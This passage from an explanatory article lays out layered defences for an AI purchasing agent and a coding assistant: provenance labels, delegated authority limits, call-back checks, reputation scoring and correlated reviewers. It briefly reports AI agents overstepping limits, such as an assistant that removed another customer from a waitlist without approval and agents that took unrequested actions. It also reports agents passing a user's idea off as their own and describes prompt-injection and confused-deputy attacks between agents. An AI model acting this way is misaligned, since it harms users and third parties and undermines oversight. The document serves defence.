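### Labelling where each claim came from

The invoice would look less convincing if a provenance label showed the source of the account number, such as "bank notice, received by email from an unknown sender on Monday". The manufacturer's policy engine could then refuse to pay any account whose source isn't the contract or a confirmed update.

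Labels also show when two reports share a source. If the supplier's shipping agent confirms the new account but its label points to the same bank notice, the confirmation is not independent evidence.

Software should attach the labels when data arrives, because models can lose track of sources. *XYEval* (2026) found that agents sometimes adopted a user's bad suggestion and presented it as their own hypothesis. The labels also have to stay attached when data passes between companies, and a supplier's signature on a label proves only that the supplier vouches for it. If the supplier's software records the forged notice as a genuine bank document, the label will be wrong.

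The manufacturer can't get this from signatures and trust scores alone. Microsoft's toolkit has both, but it doesn't verify where retrieved documents came from or record which ones influenced a decision. Microsoft is working on adding provenance to the audit log.

### Reducing authority at each hand-over

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which a search agent with no access to a door lock gets a smart-lock agent to open the front door by asking it to. The search agent can be malicious, or honest but misled by a malicious web page. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, so the request should carry only the search agent's authority, which doesn't include opening doors.

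The same rule applies when agents delegate to other agents. If the purchasing agent may spend €10,000, it can give a shipping agent authority to spend €300 on freight for order 8812, and the shipping agent can pass on no more than that. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that such limits have to be outside the model, because whether an action is harmful depends on how much authority the user granted, and the text the model reads doesn't contain that information.

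Smaller grants limit the damage from a false message but don't reveal that it is false. Somebody must still be able to pay the supplier €2,350, and that permission is enough for this fraud. Very small grants also interrupt legitimate work. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* describes this trade-off as a paradox, in which more trust between agents makes them both more successful at their tasks and more exposed.

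### Confirming through a separate channel

The buyer can call the supplier to check whether the account has really changed. The buyer should use the phone number in the contract, because an attacker who can forge a bank notice can also put a false phone number in it. If the call costs €10 in staff time, it is worth making for this invoice if the chance of a false account is above 10/2,350, or about 0.4%.

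Calling a known number is safer than trusting a familiar voice on an incoming call. Zhang and colleagues report that a system can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, and that voice-verification systems make errors up to 23% of the time on high-quality synthetic speech.

The supplier's employee must also check the number against the right source. If the employee opens the same folder and reads the same forged notice, they will confirm the false number on the call. The buyer could ask the employee to compare the number with the supplier's own bank statement. Having the buyer click a button to approve the payment is a much weaker check, since it provides no new information and people approve most of what they see.

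### Reputation when the stakes rise

A reputation score summarizes an agent's past behavior. Suppose a different supplier has filled 200 orders of €50 each without a problem, then announces a new bank account and sends an invoice for €40,000. A simple score that counts good orders would still be above 99%.

But a fraudster who planned to steal one large payment would have filled the small orders honestly too. Suppose 1% of suppliers are such fraudsters. The 200 good orders don't change this figure, because honest and dishonest suppliers produce the same record. The change of account does. If every fraudster announces one before a large invoice, and only 0.2% of honest suppliers happen to, the chance that this supplier is a fraudster is

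0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.002) ≈ 83%

These figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. A record on small orders is poor evidence about a large order, where cheating pays far more. Reputation doesn't help with the poisoned bank notice either, because that supplier is honest and has earned its good record.

A good record can make fraud easier, because other agents check less. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had groups of four agents play a game in which checking a partner's work cost a coin and relying on a wrong answer could be fatal. With a consistently reliable partner, four of six models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game with no history to 1.3. In runs where the partner failed twice after three good games, Opus averaged 2.5 checks in the games where the partner was right, about half as many as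 with no history. The partner failed on a fixed schedule regardless of the stakes, so the experiment didn't test deliberate fraud.

Constant suspicion also did badly in Chen's game. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking about as often regardless of its partner's record, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision.

It is probably better to have a program calculate the trust score than to leave the judgement to the model. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that models made poor use of their partners' histories and relied too much on what the partners were currently saying. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that models which evaluate trust remain vulnerable to attacks on the network of trust relationships. A fraudster could try such an attack by creating fake agents that vouch for each other. Microsoft's toolkit can lower trust scores over time, so that old records count for less, but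 a patient fraudster can keep the score up by placing more small orders.

The manufacturer can keep separate records for small and large orders, so that a good record on small orders reduces checks only on other small orders. A change of bank account should require a phone call even if the supplier has a perfect score.

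## Combining the tools

The manufacturer needs several tools because the evidence for each risk is in a different place. A phone call to the supplier can expose a false bank account, and a scanner may find SQL injection in the import script, but neither check would find the other problem.

| Risk | Evidence needed | Tool | When it acts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its authority | The proposed action and the rules | Policy engine, sandbox, egress allowlist | Before and during the action | A permitted action is a mistake |
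| An answer contradicts its source | The supplier's price list | Price comparison or groundedness check | Before the buyer gets the answer | The list is out of date |
| A claim from the model's memory is false | The maker's data sheet | Lookup, or asking the model several times | Before the buyer gets the answer | The sheet doesn't cover the question, and the model repeats its error |
| The agent misreports its work | The order in the database | Outcome check | Just after the action | The work leaves no record |
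| The agent gets worse over time | Results of many similar tasks | Repeated test tasks, sampled reviews | Weekly, or after each review | Small falls take weeks to detect |
| Untrusted data reaches a command | The data's path through the code | Static analyser | Before the code merges or runs | The analyser's lists omit a source or sink |
| Code lacks an ownership check | A rule on who may change what | Security test with two accounts | Before the code merges | Nobody thought of the test |
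| The agent installs a malicious package | The registry's record of the package | Name, age and malware lookup | Before installation | Nobody has reported the malware yet |
| A stranger attacks the order address | The incoming request | Authentication, patches, firewall | Before the program acts on the request | The attack is new, or the notice is false but well formed |
| An intruder is already inside | Network and host records | Intrusion detection system | During or after the break-in | Nobody acts on the alarm |
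| The sender is an impostor | A signature and a known key | Identity check | Before the agent reads the message | An attacker has misled the real sender |
| The real sender passes on a falsehood | An independent source | Provenance label, call to a known number | Before payment | Both sources rely on the same forgery |

Outcome checks, drift tests and intrusion detection work only after something has happened, so they are much more useful if the manufacturer can also stop the agent quickly and reverse what it did.

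### What OWASP and the cyber agencies cover

Published guidance covers only part of this table. One obvious starting point for a firm is OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which appeared in December 2025 and for which OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. The other is the joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies. CISA (2026), the partner responsible for US civilian cyber security, announced it on 1 May 2026.

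OWASP's top 10 risks for agentic AI include no category for false output. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, which defines each category in a line, says that agents' failures are bad outcomes and rarely bad output. But a wrong price for a bearing is bad output that becomes a bad outcome once a buyer relies on it. Three categories come close: faults that cascade through a system, abuse of people's trust in agents, and "rogue agents", which includes drift. A slide by Sotiropoulos, who chaired the list, seems to place hallucinations among the risks of generative AI in general, so the list may leave false output to be covered elsewhere.

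For false output, the agencies recommend confirming critical facts against several sources and requiring agents to show where the main parts of an answer came from. For drift, they recommend comparing an agent's current objectives with the approved ones. That would detect a changed goal, but not a rise in misread prices.

Neither document covers flaws like the SQL injection in the import script. OWASP's closest category, unexpected code execution, concerns code that runs when nobody intended it to, but the company runs the import script on purpose. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announces a separate guide to secure "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and an agent writes the code. The agencies warn about malicious packages and advise agent developers on secure development, but they don't discuss scanning or testing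 the code that agents write.

OWASP also has no category for a conventional attack on a server such as the order receiver. The agencies regard agents as ordinary IT systems that need ordinary defences, and recommend network segmentation, rate limits and anomaly detection. They don't discuss how many of the resulting alarms will be false.

Both documents cover identity between agents. Microsoft defines OWASP's category for messages between agents in terms of weak authentication or integrity checks, which wouldn't include a properly signed invoice with a false account number. The category for cascading failures might include it. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident for six of the ten categories, but not for either of these two.

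The agencies describe the problem of false messages more clearly, including agents that accept another agent's hallucination as true. However, they recommend mutual TLS between agents "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender can't later deny sending a message. Non-repudiation requires signed commands, which the agencies recommend separately.

### When two checks miss more than 4%

The agencies also recommend several overlapping layers of security, so that one failure doesn't compromise the whole system. If two checks each miss 20% of flaws, and they miss them independently, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

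That is true only if the misses are independent. Out of 100 flaws, the first check leaves 20, and the second has to catch 16 of those 20. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the second check misses half of the 20 flaws that got past the first, 10 remain instead of 4, and if it misses all 20, it adds nothing.

LSCBench provides a test of independence because six coding agents attempted the same 450 tasks. Individually, they wrote working and secure code for 16.4% to 25.1% of tasks. If their successes were independent, the chance that all six would fail on a task would be

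0.749 × 0.753 × 0.780 × 0.787 × 0.820 × 0.836 ≈ 0.237

At least one agent would then succeed on about 76% of tasks. Wu and colleagues found that at least one succeeded on 44.0%.

| Tasks with working and secure code, out of 450 | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| From at least one of the six agents | 343 | 198 |
| From all six agents | 0.04 | 19 |
| From both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 62 |

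The agents tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 55% of the tasks that Claude Fable 5 got right, but only 14.5% of those that Claude Fable 5 got wrong.

Unequal difficulty can produce this pattern even if the agents have nothing in common. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, and each of two checks misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Each check then misses 20% overall. Even if the two err independently on any given flaw, together they miss

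0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.35² = 6.25%

The other cause is a shared blind spot, where the agents make the same mistake for the same reason. In the LocalAI task, for example, all six agents left out the same restriction, which the instructions didn't mention.

LSCBench's results only partly separate these causes. Success varied widely between the benchmark's eight groups of weaknesses. If successes were independent within each group, at least one agent would succeed on about 71% of tasks. Differences between the groups therefore explain only about 5 of the 32 percentage points between 76% and 44%. The rest comes from unequal difficulty within the groups, shared blind spots, or both.

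The distinction matters when a firm decides whether to add reviewers. If each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of finding a hard flaw, and they err independently, at least one will find it 83% of the time. But if all five lack the same fact needed to find the flaw, they will probably all miss it.

### Using one model to check another

A second model can still help, since the pooled 44.0% is well above the best agent's 25.1%. In one task, agents rebuilt a service that attaches storage to a computer. Four of the six passed command arguments as a list, which prevents command injection, while Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 pasted them into a single string. In another task, only GPT-5.6 Sol failed to handle an empty list in an image library, and malformed images crashed its program. A reviewer based on one of the other models might have caught these flaws.

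But the 44.0% counts a task if any of the six programs was secure, and only the researchers' hidden tests revealed which one. The manufacturer would have to choose a program without those tests, so the figure doesn't predict what such a reviewer would achieve.

The agents also wrote code separately and didn't review each other's work. Wu and colleagues suggest that having a second model review the first one's code would catch more flaws, but they didn't test this. Reviewing may be easier than writing, since agents in the ETH Zurich experiments found most of the known flaws in their own code when asked to look for bugs.

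Switching to another maker's tool doesn't guarantee independence either. In Firouzi and Ghafari's test, CodeQL and Semgrep together found about 58% of the vulnerable programs, but they would have found about 70% if their detections were independent. The manufacturer would probably gain more by giving the second check different information. It could tell the reviewing model which addresses the import script may contact, or run the script on a hostile price list.

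This also applies to the agencies' advice to have redundant agents validate each other's outputs. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Three agents that read the same forged bank notice may all approve the payment, and so may a person who checks no other source.

### What extra checks cost

Each new check adds false alarms. If six checks each independently flag 3% of good work, together they will flag about 17% of it (1 − 0.97⁶). An agent that does 50 tasks a day would then set off about eight false alarms daily. The number will be lower if the checks tend to flag the same tasks. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms are likely to become less careful.

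*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on limiting what agents can do. One of them examined 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and putting up with constant requests for approval. Many people will choose unrestricted access if the requests become annoying enough.

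A policy engine adds almost no delay, while a second model can take seconds and a person can take hours. Isolation also slows a system down: IsolateGPT, a system in Rashidi's survey that keeps third-party components apart, added less than 30% to the running time of most queries tested. It makes sense to run the fast checks on every action and save the slow ones for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

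Security tools can also become targets because many need broad access. A monitor that reads all of the purchasing agent's mail, logs and database records may have more access than the agent, and an intruder who takes over the monitor gets all of that access. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by giving the monitor read-only copies without the passwords. The agencies also recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, so a compromised agent can't erase the evidence.

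The software that contains an agent can also have flaws. Rashidi confirmed a flaw in runc, a program many container systems use, that let a malicious container reach the host's files. Two more were in Claude Code, which asks users whether they trust a project before starting work. One could let the project's code run before the user answered, and the other could leak data, including the user's Anthropic keys. All three now have fixes. Contestants at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin also demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

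### The case for a few strong controls

Somebody has to update and test each control and respond to its alarms, so a small firm could reasonably choose two or three controls that it can maintain well over a dozen that it would neglect.

A denylist of forbidden commands is a weak control because there is often another way to write the same command. In work that Rashidi reviews, researchers collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. The owner of a fragile list may wrongly believe that the agent can't delete files. By contrast, the Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call before it runs, reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero under a strict policy. That result comes from a different test and assumes that the attacker can't compromise the checking system.

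Suppose one well-maintained check misses 10% of flaws, and the same effort spread over three checks leaves each missing 40%. If the three were independent, they would together miss 0.4³ = 6.4%, which is better than the single check. But if 15% of flaws are invisible to all three, and their other misses are independent, they miss

0.15 + 0.85 × (0.25/0.85)³ ≈ 17%

The single check is then clearly better. These rates are invented, but the comparison depends heavily on how much the weak checks have in common.

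Adding a check can make another one less effective. Liu and Gao's models missed real vulnerabilities because an analyser had wrongly reported the code as safe. A programmer may also read the import script less carefully if they know that a scanner and a reviewing model have passed it.

This argument applies only to checks on the same risk. The manufacturer's sandbox won't catch a wrong price, however well it is maintained. A sensible compromise is one good check for each risk the firm faces, plus a second where a miss would be very expensive and different evidence is available. Research offers little help in choosing the best combination because, as Rashidi found, researchers almost never compare isolation systems and permission systems on the same benchmark.

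### What the purchasing agent needs first

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to extend their access gradually. An agent that can commit the manufacturer to a €10,000 order goes beyond that advice. If the manufacturer wants one anyway, it should add the agent's jobs one at a time and get the checks for each job working before the agent starts it.

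Before giving an agent any job, the manufacturer needs containment, short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, and a tested way to stop the agent. It should also require a phone call before anyone pays into a changed bank account. The call is needed only when an account changes, and it protects against fraud even without an agent.

The agent can start with price questions, because it only has to read data to answer them. A program compares each quoted price with the supplier's list. The weekly test tasks should also start now, since the manufacturer needs a baseline before it can detect drift.

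Orders come next. They need the requesting buyer's own spending limit, a person's approval for large amounts, and a check that the right order reached the database. Approval should depend on whether the action can be undone as well as on its cost. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and couldn't undo it, and a spending limit would not have prevented this.

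The import script can come later, when a programmer has time to supervise it. The request should specify secure code and what the script may access. The programmer runs a scanner on the script and tests it with a malicious price list before merging it.

The manufacturer should open the order address only once authentication works, the receiver runs on a separate machine, and someone can respond to alarms. Until then, suppliers can email their notices. The manufacturer should leave negotiation with the supplier's agent until last, because it has the least evidence about whether that agent's claims are true. Signatures and fixed message fields help, but much of the protection will still come from spending limits.

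### Why a coding assistant needs a different order

Suppose a programmer uses a coding assistant on a personal laptop. The assistant accepts no connections from the internet, makes no payments and doesn't deal with other companies' agents. So the programmer can leave out signed messages and provenance labels, and probably doesn't need a separate intrusion detection system.

Containment matters even more here, because the assistant runs commands all day, reads code written by strangers, and shares a disk with the programmer's private files and keys. The first steps are to turn on the sandbox, move the keys out of the assistant's reach and install updates promptly. The two Claude Code flaws took effect when a user opened an untrusted project, so it is safer to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable virtual machine.

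The second tool is version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file. Rashidi cites a test in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. Version control lets the programmer see and undo unrequested changes to the project's files.

Checks on the code come third. They include running ordinary tests, asking for secure code, reviewing the code in a separate prompt, and looking up each new package before installing it. Weekly drift tests are probably not worth the effort for one person, who will soon notice if the assistant's code stops working.

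The purchasing agent needs output checks earlier because its mistakes are harder to notice and undo. A programmer can run a faulty program, see it fail and restore yesterday's version. A buyer can't tell just by looking at €4.10 that it is wrong, and the supplier may refuse to take back 500 bearings. If the programmer later puts the code on a public server, its security flaws become just as hard to notice, so a scanner and security tests should come before the release.
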